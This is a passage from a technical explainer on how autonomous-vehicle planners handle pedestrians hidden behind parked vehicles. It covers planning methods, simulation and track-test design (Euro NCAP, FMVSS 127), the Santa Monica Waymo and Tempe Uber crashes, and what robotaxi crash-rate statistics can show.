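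The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) instead keeps an emergency plan ready. The car drives as if nobody will appear, but only while it could still stop safely if somebody did.

1. The planner samples many possible changes of speed and joins them into a tree of plans covering the next five seconds.
2. It drops any plan that would cause a collision if visible road users moved as predicted and nobody came out of hiding.
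3. It also drops a plan if, at the end of any stage, the car could no longer brake to a stop without entering a place that someone might have reached.
4. It picks the remaining plan that is smoothest and closest to the desired speed, and starts again 0.2 seconds later. If no plan remains, the car carries out the stop that the planner checked in the previous round.

Since every round starts with a checked stop in reserve, the car always has a way to avoid a collision. This guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state, it perfectly detects everyone in its line of sight, and the sets contain everything other road users might do. Nyberg and colleagues limit the sets using traffic rules and promise safety only for encounters with hidden road users who obey them, so the guarantee may not cover a child who runs into the road between parked cars.

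Their demonstration uses a hidden vehicle rather than a pedestrian. A car travelling at 50 km/h approaches the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle behind it, and the car's view ahead shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The first version of the planner made no allowance for hidden vehicles and could not stop the car in time. The second added a safety filter, a separate check that overrides dangerous plans. With the filter, the car braked hard after about two seconds whether or not anything was behind the crest, and if the road was clear it then accelerated rapidly until the filter was triggered again. The full planner slowed the car smoothly in advance. The last two versions both avoided the hidden vehicle, so they would score equally on collisions, even though they differ in how hard they brake on an empty road.

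### Planning with probabilities

A POMDP planner's belief gives each possibility a probability, so it can represent some hidden positions as much more likely than others, which a reachable set cannot do. At every step, the planner simulates each candidate plan in many situations drawn from this belief and averages the penalties. It then carries out the first action of the plan with the lowest average penalty.

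Suppose the designer treats a collision as equivalent to 10,000 seconds of delay, and slowing down for the van adds 2 seconds. The planner slows down only if this reduces the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 5,000. The planner can't guarantee safety, because it is designed to accept small risks.

Sampling can also make the planner overlook a risk it should not accept. Nyberg and colleagues note that planners of this kind struggle with rare events. If there is a 1% chance of a child behind the van and the planner draws 100 independent samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains a child, in which case nothing in the calculation favours slowing down.

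*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* addresses this problem with a planner based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions both to get what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. The planner scores a plan higher for making progress, avoiding collisions, and being likely to reveal whether a pedestrian is there. It represents its belief with 100 particles, each a guess about whether a pedestrian exists and where she is.

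The study adds two mechanisms. The first, conditional reset, applies when a particle's pedestrian should have walked into view but the sensors have detected nobody. An ordinary update would treat this as evidence that she does not exist. The reset instead moves her back to where she started, provided that spot is still hidden, because she may be waiting. The second, hypothesis injection, makes a chosen share of the imagined pedestrians surge forward, turn back or freeze while the planner compares its options.

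In 600 simulated runs, a car approached a 10-metre-long obstacle at 36 km/h and a pedestrian came out from behind it in one of five ways. The active-inference planner collided in 5.3% of runs, compared with 82.2% for a planner that reacted only to visible people, 41.3% for one that always slowed to a fixed speed near the obstacle, and 27.5% for one trained by reinforcement learning. The active-inference planner collided most often when the pedestrian started slowly and then sped up as the car got close, in 15% of those runs.

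These results depend heavily on the planner's starting belief that a pedestrian is present. The 5.3% collision rate was for a starting belief of 80%, and the rate rose to 12.0% at 40%, 29.3% at 20% and 75.0% at zero. Injection can't help at zero, because there are no imagined pedestrians whose behaviour it could change.

Every run contained a pedestrian, so an 80% belief that one was present was, if anything, too low for this test. On a real street, very few parked vehicles hide someone who is about to step out. A planner that assumed 80% everywhere would slow down for all of them, and the study reports no runs on an empty road that would show how much this delays the car. The study suggests that a vision-language model could set the belief from the scene, for example by raising it for a bus stopped at a crossing, but its experiments did not test this.

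### Deadlock and the value of a better view

Worst-case assumptions can bring a car to a permanent halt. Suppose the planner lets the car pass the van only if the car could stop before a hidden child reached the lane. While the car waits behind the van, its view does not improve and the reachable set grows until it fills the hidden area, so the condition for moving off is never met. Driving more slowly does not always help, because the earlier formula gave no safe speed for a running child and a narrow gap.

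A car whose view is blocked can move to a place with a better view. Zhang and Fisac work out when this is safe by treating it as a game between the car and a hidden pursuer trying to cause a collision. In the first stage, the pursuer knows where the car is, but the car has no information about the pursuer. The second stage begins when the pursuer comes into view, after which each can respond to the other.

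Solving the second stage first gives a danger zone around the car, which contains every position from which the pursuer could force a collision whatever the car did. The planner then checks each point along a proposed path. If a pursuer could be in the danger zone at any of these points without having come into view, the path is unsafe. Otherwise the car can go ahead, because it would detect anyone dangerous in time to get away.

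This makes a cautious sideways movement worthwhile even though it brings no progress at first. Zhang and Fisac give the example of overtaking a slow truck on a two-way road. The car slows down and edges towards the oncoming lane until it can see past the truck, while making sure it can still pull back in. A car behind a parked van can do much the same.

The guarantee holds for the worst-case pursuer if the assumed limits on movement are right and the car accurately detects what is in view. The game includes only one hidden pursuer at a time. The car must avoid everywhere any others could reach, so a long row of parked vans could bring back much of the caution the method is meant to remove.

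A better view can't resolve every deadlock. If the child could still reach the car before its brakes can respond, even from the best position in the lane, the planner has to assume a lower running speed, rely on her to obey traffic rules, or accept some risk. A POMDP planner accepts risk explicitly, by assigning a penalty to a collision. A planner with a formal guarantee can take the same risk less visibly, through its assumptions about what hidden people will do.

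### Learning from another driver's braking

A planner can sometimes find out about a hidden pedestrian from someone who has a better view. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, describe a car whose view of a pedestrian is blocked by two other vehicles. One of these slows down, and the most likely reason is that somebody is crossing in front of it. If *x* is a possible state of the hidden area and *u* is the other driver's action, the planner updates its belief as follows:

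b(x | u) ∝ b(x) × P(u | x)

To estimate P(u | x), Sun and colleagues learn from recorded driving what people try to avoid, such as delay and discomfort. They assume that the probability of an action falls exponentially as it causes more of these. People rarely brake on an empty road because it delays them, so when a driver brakes, it suggests that something is on the road.

Suppose the planner starts with a 5% belief that a pedestrian is crossing, and the other driver brakes 80% of the time if there is a pedestrian and 10% of the time if there isn't. If the driver brakes, the planner's belief rises to about 30%. If the driver carries on, it falls to about 1%. Lowering the belief is dangerous because the driver may be looking at a phone, or the van may hide the pedestrian from both cars. The method therefore gives no guarantee, and it is safer to use it to slow the car down than to speed it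 up.

Replayed traffic doesn't fairly test a planner like this, because recorded drivers can't brake for a pedestrian the tester added. They drive on, and the planner treats this as evidence that nobody is there. A fair test needs simulated drivers who respond to the pedestrian, but only when they could see her.

### What caution costs

Ma and colleagues compared two kinds of caution by modifying their simple car-following planner. One version aims for 30% of the usual speed everywhere. The other brakes for virtual hazards that it adds near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. The researchers chose 30% so that the two versions would cover similar distances in a separate set of scenes.

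The table gives the results for the 61 Anticipatory pedestrian tests, in which the search had found a safe manoeuvre only if the pedestrian was visible earlier. The researchers measured distance with the pedestrian removed.

| Version | Pedestrians hit, masked | Pedestrians hit, unoccluded | Safe responses, masked | Median distance in 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 7.2% | 0% | 40.9 m |
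| Slower everywhere | 11.6% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 23.9 m |
| Virtual hazards | 23.7% | 7.2% | 9.9% | 17.1 m |

Both versions avoided most of the pedestrians whom the ordinary planner hit. But the version that simply drove more slowly hit half as many pedestrians as the one with virtual hazards, and also got 40% further.

These results come from a small set of tests and one simple way of adding virtual hazards, so they don't show that occlusion-aware planning is pointless. With hidden vehicles, the slower version again had fewer collisions (11.1%, compared with 16.0% for the version with virtual hazards). But the version with virtual hazards travelled farther (49.3 metres, compared with 36.7) and gave a safe response in more tests (35.7%, compared with 19.9%). This is probably because a hidden car can come only from a crossing lane, while a pedestrian could be behind any parked vehicle, so the planner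 has to slow down in fewer places. Measuring distance over four seconds in these scenes also favours the slower version, because they all contain hiding places. On an open road with none, it would still drive at 30% of the usual speed.

The rates of safe responses are a reason for caution about both. The slower version did not hit 88.4% of the pedestrians, but it gave a safe response in only 6.1% of tests. A run doesn't count as a safe response if the car arrives late, and in the experiment that varied the reaction window, the slower version was late in every masked situation. In many of its apparent successes, the car may therefore just have been somewhere else when the pedestrian crossed.

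In paired runs, a planner that uses virtual hazards can hit more people when they are revealed than when they are masked. In the Reactive tests, it hit 2.0% of pedestrians when they were revealed and 0.4% when they were masked. For cyclists, the figures were 22.3% and 10.1%. The planner slows down for virtual hazards beside parked vehicles when it cannot see past them. Once it has a clear view, it drops those hazards and drives like the ordinary version.

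### Retraining a planner with safe manoeuvres

A developer can also try to teach a planner caution instead of programming it. Ma and colleagues retrained the learned planner LatentDriver on safe manoeuvres that their search had found in other recordings. In these demonstrations the car never speeds up, with a preference for staying in the lane and braking gently where that is enough. The training data was half demonstrations and half ordinary recorded driving. They trained a control version for the same number of steps on ordinary recordings alone.

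| Measure | Recordings only | Recordings and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden road users hit, Reactive tests | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Safe responses, Reactive tests | 6.5% | 37.8% |
| Car late, or hazard never set off, Reactive tests | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| At-fault contact with other road users, all tests | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Mean distance in 8 seconds with the hazard removed, all tests | 71.1 m | 58.4 m |

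The 484 Reactive tests include cyclists and vehicles as well as pedestrians. Compared with retraining without them, the demonstrations prevented more than two-thirds of the collisions, but they reduced the distance covered by 18% and led to more contact with other road users. Before any retraining, LatentDriver covered 103.1 metres and had contact with other road users in 17.5% of tests, so both retrained versions were slower than the original and hit fewer of them.

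Some of the improvement comes from driving more slowly. Ma and colleagues scaled down the control version's movements until it covered the same distance as the version trained on demonstrations. Slowing the control down in this way achieved 57% of the reduction in collisions. The rest, about 23.5 percentage points, must come from better responses. In about 115 tests where the version trained on demonstrations drove at least as far as the control, its collision rate was 42.0%, compared with 77.1% for the control.

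There is less evidence that the planner learned to allow for people it can't see. The collision figures are for Reactive tests, in which the planner can avoid a collision by braking after the person comes into view. The reduction was almost the same, at 55.4 points, when nothing hid the road users from the planner. Retraining seems mainly to have corrected LatentDriver's failure to brake for people in view.

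Leaving out the demonstrations recorded with a clear view produced a less hesitant planner. It hit slightly more of the hidden road users (26.9%), but it covered 65.1 metres, had contact with others in 2.4% of tests and responded safely more often (41.9%). A developer who looked only at collisions with hidden road users would choose the version trained with those demonstrations.

Ma and colleagues also tested the retrained planner in 148 encounters from ordinary recordings, with no added hazards. It touched the other road user in 23.4% of them, compared with 3.4% for the control, mostly because recorded vehicles, which could not brake, ran into it from behind. When the following vehicles could brake, the share was 4.1% if they responded almost at once and 6.1% if they observed the car a second late. Replay therefore exaggerated the danger, but the retrained planner did hesitate more, stopping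 in about 29 of the encounters compared with 4 for the control.

### How a cautious planner can pass unfairly

A planner can do well in a test because the test shares its assumptions. If a planner allows for people walking at up to 1.5 m/s and the tester never uses a faster pedestrian, the planner's guarantee will hold in every run, but the test won't show what happens with a running child. The active-inference experiment has a milder form of this problem. Its planner allows for pedestrians who surge, turn back or freeze, and three of the five kinds of pedestrian in the test speed up, turn back or stop. It is sensible to prepare for these behaviours, but the test gives little evidence about behaviour the designers did not think of.

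The tester should therefore choose hiding places, speeds and behaviour without reference to the planner's settings, and include some pedestrians who exceed the limits it assumes. The results for these pedestrians should be grouped separately. A collision with a child who runs faster than the planner assumed doesn't disprove its guarantee, but the impact speed indicates how severe the collision is when the assumption fails.

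Perfect detection within the line of sight is a less obvious advantage, because a planner with memory assumes that places that looked empty were empty. Suppose that, in the worked example, a woman is standing on the pavement 21 metres from the car's starting position. She is in plain view for the first 1.6 seconds, but the detector misses her, and then the van hides her. At two seconds the reachable set begins at 22 metres, so the planner has ruled out the place where she is standing, while a planner with no memory would still allow for someone there.

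A test needs both a visibility mask and a perception error model with misses lasting a second or more to produce this failure. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a small margin at the edge of the visible area as hidden. In this example, a margin of 1 metre would barely bring the woman back into the set at two seconds, and would not cover someone standing half a metre closer to the car.

The scoring can also reward a car for stopping. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* defines its pass rate as the share of runs without a collision, so a car that stopped short of the obstacle and stayed there would pass every time. Ma and colleagues define a safe response more strictly, but a car can still meet their definition by stopping, provided it stops in time and the pedestrian sets off.

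Repeating the tests with the pedestrian removed shows how much progress the planner makes and how hard it brakes when no one is there. An ordinary planner slowed down until it makes the same progress is also a useful comparison, as Ma and colleagues did for LatentDriver. If the occlusion-aware planner hits as many people as the slowed one, the test gives no reason to prefer it to a lower speed limit.

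## Checking the results against track tests and road crashes

The simulated collisions depend on assumptions about when a car's sensors detect a child and how quickly its brakes respond. Track tests measure both on a real car, using a child-sized dummy. Road crashes also show where people step out and how fast cars are going when they do, under conditions that no test designer chose.

### Two official tests with a hidden child

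Two official tests have a dummy walk out from behind parked vehicles. One is in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which helps determine the safety ratings of new cars in Europe. A companion document, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), gives the distances. The other is in a US regulation, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), published in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

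Both tests assess automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a human driver fails to. They therefore test how a car reacts, which is only part of a planner's job.

| | Euro NCAP | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10 to 60 km/h | 10 to 50 km/h |
| Child's speed | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Light | Day and night | Day only |
| Side the child comes from | The kerb side | The right |
| Where an unbraked car would hit her | A quarter, half or three-quarters of the way across its front | Halfway across |
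| Gap between the car and the parked vehicles | 1 m | At least 1.15 m, and at least 2.2 m from the car's centreline |
| Gap between the nearest parked vehicle and her path | 1 m | 1 m |
| Result | Graded by impact speed | Any contact is a failure |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 |

These distances are enough to estimate the reaction window. For a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at 50 km/h, with its sensor 1.5 metres behind the front bumper, the window is about 1.65 seconds in the US test. In the European test, it is about 1.1, 1.4 or 1.75 seconds, depending on how far across the car's front the child would be at impact.

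With the half-second delay and 8 m/s² braking used earlier, the car needs 1.37 seconds to stop. It would pass the US test and avoid the child at two of the three European contact points, but it would hit her at about 26 km/h at the one nearest the kerb.

Small changes in the layout matter. For a child walking at 5 km/h, every 10 centimetres between the sensor's path and the parked vehicles adds about 0.07 seconds to the window, which raises the highest speed from which the car can stop by about 4 km/h. In November 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) corrected its test in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) because the test was harder than intended for very narrow cars at the edge of the permitted tolerances.

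Euro NCAP gives partial credit for a slower impact. At a test speed of 60 km/h, a car gets full marks for avoiding the child, three-quarters for hitting her at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h, a quarter at up to 30 km/h and nothing above that. For the US rule, the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to permit contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests.

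The Alliance reasonably pointed out that in NHTSA's own research on three vehicles, the moment when braking began varied by at least 0.15 seconds. For a car braking at 8 m/s², a difference of 0.15 seconds changes the highest speed from which it can stop in time by almost 9 km/h, so one successful run near the limit is weak evidence that the next will succeed. NHTSA replied that manufacturers control how much their vehicles vary, and that every vehicle they sell has to meet the minimum. That is a good argument for a strict legal standard, but a researcher who wants to know how often a car would avoid the child still needs repeated runs.

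The US test is not yet compulsory. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days, although NHTSA's announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA's reason is that current systems struggle at high speeds and in poor light. Those difficulties don't obviously apply to the hidden-child test, which takes place in daylight at no more than 50 km/h, but the delay would cover the whole standard. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

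### What a fixed layout leaves out

The tests' biggest omission for a self-driving car is its choice of approach speed. In the US test, the laboratory holds the car at the test speed from 4 seconds before the planned impact until the car warns or brakes. Euro NCAP also fixes the speed until the system intervenes. This makes sense for emergency braking, because a human driver has already chosen how fast to pass the parked cars, but a self-driving planner makes that choice itself. A test at 50 km/h doesn't reward a planner that would normally pass at 25 km/h or penalise one that would normally pass at 50.

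To test a planner, a laboratory could keep the parked vehicles and the dummy but let the car choose its own speed and position in the lane. It should then repeat the run without the dummy, as in simulation, to measure how much the car slows when nobody is there. FMVSS 127 already has a limited check of this kind, which catches systems that brake hard for parked cars. The car drives at 80 km/h between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart, and its automatic braking system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration.

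Manufacturers can also prepare for a layout they know in advance. The US test can use any car speed within its range, so a car can't pass by working at only one speed, but the dummy always moves at 5 km/h. If the dummy moved at 10 km/h in the same layout, the window for a car travelling at 50 km/h would fall from 1.65 to about 0.86 seconds, and the car in the example would hit the dummy at about 38 km/h. The car could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 24 km/h or less.

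Euro NCAP has begun to vary its tests. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's Dr van Ratingen says, "We need to step away from those single point optimisations." The current protocol includes "robustness layers", which are changes to the standard test. For the hidden-child test, these include a walking speed of 3 or 8 km/h, a starting point 3 metres from the point of impact instead of 4, and a different crossing angle. Three further variations combine different starting positions and parked vehicles. In one, the child walks out between two parked cars, and in another, the taller vehicle is next to the child's path.

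These changes have little effect on the rating, so a car that copes only with the standard layout can still get most of the points. Ten robustness layers share 0.25 of the 2.5 points for the hidden-child tests, which makes each layer worth 0.025 points, or 1% of the total. The laboratory tries the different arrangements of parked vehicles only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks. Otherwise, the manufacturer provides evidence from ordinary driving.

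The protocol's system of predictions may be its most useful part for anyone testing a simulator. Before any track tests, the manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speed and contact point, and may use simulation to do so. The laboratory then picks combinations at random, normally three from the standard range and two from the extended range for each of the day and night tests. It allows a tolerance of 2 km/h when checking whether the impact speed is in the predicted band.

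A tester could check a simulation of hidden pedestrians against a track test. She would build the track layout in the simulator and record its predictions for when the child dummy becomes visible, when the planner receives the dummy's position, when braking starts and how fast any impact is. Then she would run the test with a real car. If the dummy came into view on time but the detector took 0.3 seconds longer than predicted, she would need to change the perception error model but could leave the visibility mask as it was. Comparing only the collisions could hide this error, because a second wrong assumption can cancel it out. A perfect match would support the simulator only for that dummy, lighting and layout.

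NHTSA acknowledges that some real-world variability "cannot be tested in an efficient way" through a standard like this. It uses a separate analysis to connect the track results to expected benefits on the road. A fixed test can set a minimum that every car must meet, but its scenarios are not a random sample of streets.

### Blind spots in international rules

The international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, goes beyond a single test layout and provides a framework for choosing test scenarios for automated driving. It separates dangers that arise from perception, surrounding traffic and control of the vehicle. Perception includes both blind spots and sensor limits, so a developer has to consider people who are hidden as well as people whom the sensors detect badly. This matches the distinction between a visibility mask and a perception error model. But the framework covers limited-access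 highways, where there should be no parked vans or children on the pavement. Most of its specific scenarios therefore would not transfer to a city street, although its categories would.

The UN's regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, has a similar limit. It requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h, but only if nothing blocks the car's view of the pedestrian. The regulation covers roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use, so the requirement is a safeguard for an unusual event.

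The UN's newer, general framework for automated driving relies less on individual tests. Manufacturers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Authorities audit it and check it with track and road tests, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles once they are in use. A safety case can include much better evidence about hidden pedestrians than a single dummy test, such as paired runs and results at different approach speeds. But the quality of the evidence depends heavily on which scenarios the manufacturer includes and how closely the auditor examines them. Even thousands of simulated crossings could be poor evidence if the planner received every pedestrian's position, hidden or not.

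### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

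The car, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside, had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left into 24th Street and headed north. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the right rear door of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a very large SUV. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

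The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the side of the road.

Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she emerged and hit her at under 6 mph, whereas its modelled human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Soon after the crash, Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, pointed out that this comparison was difficult to verify because the company had not released a video. If both speeds are right, the modelled human's car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy at impact.

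The modelled human driver also starts at 17 mph, so the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have been driving at 12 mph past a queue of parents' cars.

The car's approach is the main subject of NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, which the agency opened on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists the questions under investigation: whether the car used appropriate caution, how its software is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what it did after the impact.

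The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of one with a 15 mph limit. The car was travelling at 17 mph, well below the 25 mph limit. According to the rough calculation in the section on judging collisions, which assumed constant braking, the car could have stopped in time from about 15 mph. If the lower limit had extended a little further and the car had obeyed it, the collision might not have happened, though the margin is too small to be sure.

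The published figures are consistent with the car having obeyed the lower limit. It had turned out of a junction and was probably still speeding up, and gentle acceleration would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the few metres between the end of the slower zone and the point where it began braking. But a car can obey the limit without driving carefully enough. A planner that assumed the danger ended at the sign would have sped up beside the queue from which the girl emerged.

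NHTSA says the pedestrian ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign as the hiding place. A tester reconstructing the crash should use the more detailed version, because the difference affects what a careful planner should expect. Children get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time, but a planner that adds phantom pedestrians only beside vehicles parked at the kerb would not have added one in this queue.

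The girl's direction also matters. The queue was in the opposite lane, so she came from the car's left and had almost crossed in front of it when it hit her near the right headlight. At a running speed of 2.8 m/s, she would have been clear in perhaps another 0.2 seconds. A small timing error could therefore turn this collision into a near miss in a reconstruction that uses only one starting time. A tester should vary her starting time and speed, and report the range of impact speeds for several approach speeds.

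Neither official track test covers this crash. In both, the child comes from the car's near side at walking pace, past stationary vehicles on that side. The closest match is Euro NCAP's variation with a child walking between two parked cars, but the laboratory runs it only on request.

The NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation in early September 2026, with no finding on its probable cause. NHTSA's inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December. NHTSA has since opened a separate inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that this inquiry concerns school buses, so it is not an outcome of the Santa Monica case.

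To judge the car's approach speed, investigators would need to know how the software processed the scene before the girl appeared. It may have had the school zone, the time, the crossing guard and the queue in its data without slowing for any of them. Measuring how fast careful people drive past that school at the same time of day would also help. Waymo's faster braking would not excuse an approach at 17 mph if most of them passed the queue at 10, but the case against the car would be much weaker if they passed at 20. Even then, some people would reasonably expect a robotaxi to do better than local drivers.

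### The Tempe crash

In Santa Monica, vehicles hid the pedestrian until shortly before the impact. The best-known death involving a self-driving car happened in nearly the opposite conditions. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 final report found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

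At about 44 mph (70 km/h), a car with a half-second delay and braking of 8 m/s² needs about 1.7 seconds of warning to stop in time. The software had more than three times that, but its classification of the pedestrian kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the class changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It predicted that she would stay where she was when it labelled her an unknown object, and could predict that she would travel along the lane when it labelled her a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

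The software determined only 1.2 seconds before impact that the pedestrian was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

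A visibility mask would not have revealed any of this. Herzberg was in view, so the mask would have left her in the planner's input, and the simulator would have supplied the correct class and a steady velocity. Given that information, an ordinary planner would have braked in plenty of time. The runs with and without the mask would have been identical, which might have reassured a tester.

A perception error model could have exposed the fault if the tester had used it to change the pedestrian's label while she crossed, then passed the result to the car's own tracker and predictor so that they lost her history. Randomly removing her from a few frames or moving her by half a metre would not have been enough. Fitting the error model to the final object list could also have worked, if the recordings included somebody pushing a bicycle across a road at night. But a developer who didn't think of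 such people when designing the software might well have had no recordings of them either.

Track tests come closer because they use the real detector. FMVSS 127 includes a test in which an unobstructed adult dummy crosses in darkness. But the dummy has no bicycle, and a car that recognises it perfectly might still have trouble recognising a person with a bicycle. Euro NCAP has a robustness layer for pedestrians of different appearance, which relies on the manufacturer's evidence from ordinary driving.

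The two crashes also call for different fixes. Better tracking would have given the Uber car several more seconds to respond. In Santa Monica, no tracker could have followed the girl through the other vehicles, so the remaining options were to approach more slowly, take a different position in the lane or respond even faster.

### Pedestrian crash rates

Individual crashes show how a system can fail, but not how often. To judge frequency, researchers compare the system's crashes per mile with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Waymo, and Waymo did much of the analysis itself.

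In a 2025 study, Waymo researchers analyzed 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. They reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than they estimated for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. It would take a very serious error in the human estimate to remove a difference that large. The fleet has since passed 200 million miles.

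The percentage can still sound more precise than it is, because injuries to pedestrians are rare. If, to use invented numbers, human drivers would have had 38 crashes that injured pedestrians and robotaxis had 3 over the same distance, the reduction would be 92%. A standard 95% interval that accounts only for chance variation in the robotaxi count would run from about 77% to 98%. Uncertainty in the human estimate would widen it, since people don't report some crashes to the police and robotaxi companies have to report far less serious ones.

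Crash rates do have one important advantage over Waymo's human model, because they reflect how fast a car approaches a hazard. A car that slows down before it reaches a parked van has fewer crashes, and a crash caused by approaching too fast still counts, however well the car brakes. If the 92% reduction holds up, it is good evidence that the whole system protects pedestrians better than average human drivers do in the places where it operates.

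The overall crash rate is much weaker evidence about hidden pedestrians. In the invented example, suppose that 10% of the human drivers' 38 crashes, or about 4, would have involved someone who came out from behind an obstruction. If all 3 robotaxi crashes also involved hidden pedestrians, the robotaxis would have reduced such crashes by only about 21%, while eliminating all the others. If the share were 40%, the same 3 crashes would mean a reduction of about 80%. An overall rate can't distinguish these possibilities, and with so few crashes, even a breakdown by crash type would be very uncertain.

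Official crash records can give some information about that share. The US system for classifying pedestrian crashes separates a "dart-out", in which something blocked the driver's view until just before impact, from a "dash", in which the pedestrian ran into the road in plain view. These categories are useful for finding cases to reconstruct but less reliable for measuring how often occlusion causes crashes. The police may have only the driver's word that the view was blocked, and a distracted driver has an obvious reason to say so.

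An obstacle that blocks a human driver's view does not always block a robotaxi's. A roof-mounted sensor can see over a low car that would hide a child from a driver. Moving vehicles can hide people from both. In February 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been following closely behind a large truck. Wessling reports that the truck kept the car from detecting the cyclist earlier. A count of pedestrians emerging from behind parked cars would exclude this crash, though the planning problem is much the same.

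The rate also combines different software versions and many kinds of street. Waymo's fifth-generation system was driving in Santa Monica, and a later version might do better or worse beside a school queue without changing the overall rate much. A low rate for Waymo also doesn't show how safe PDM-Closed, or any other research planner that has never driven those roads, would be.

A self-driving car can have a low crash rate on real streets and a high collision rate in simulated tests, because the tests contain a different mix of encounters. To correct for that difference, testers need to know how often people emerge from cover and how much warning the car gets.

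Robotaxi companies could collect these figures without waiting for more crashes. Whenever someone came out from behind an obstruction near the car's path, the company could record the car's speed when the person became visible, the reaction window and the hardest braking. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week should have many more of these encounters than injuries. If companies published these records with the mileage and type of street, testers could replace the guessed weights in their simulations with real numbers and see whether the cars slow down before anyone appears.
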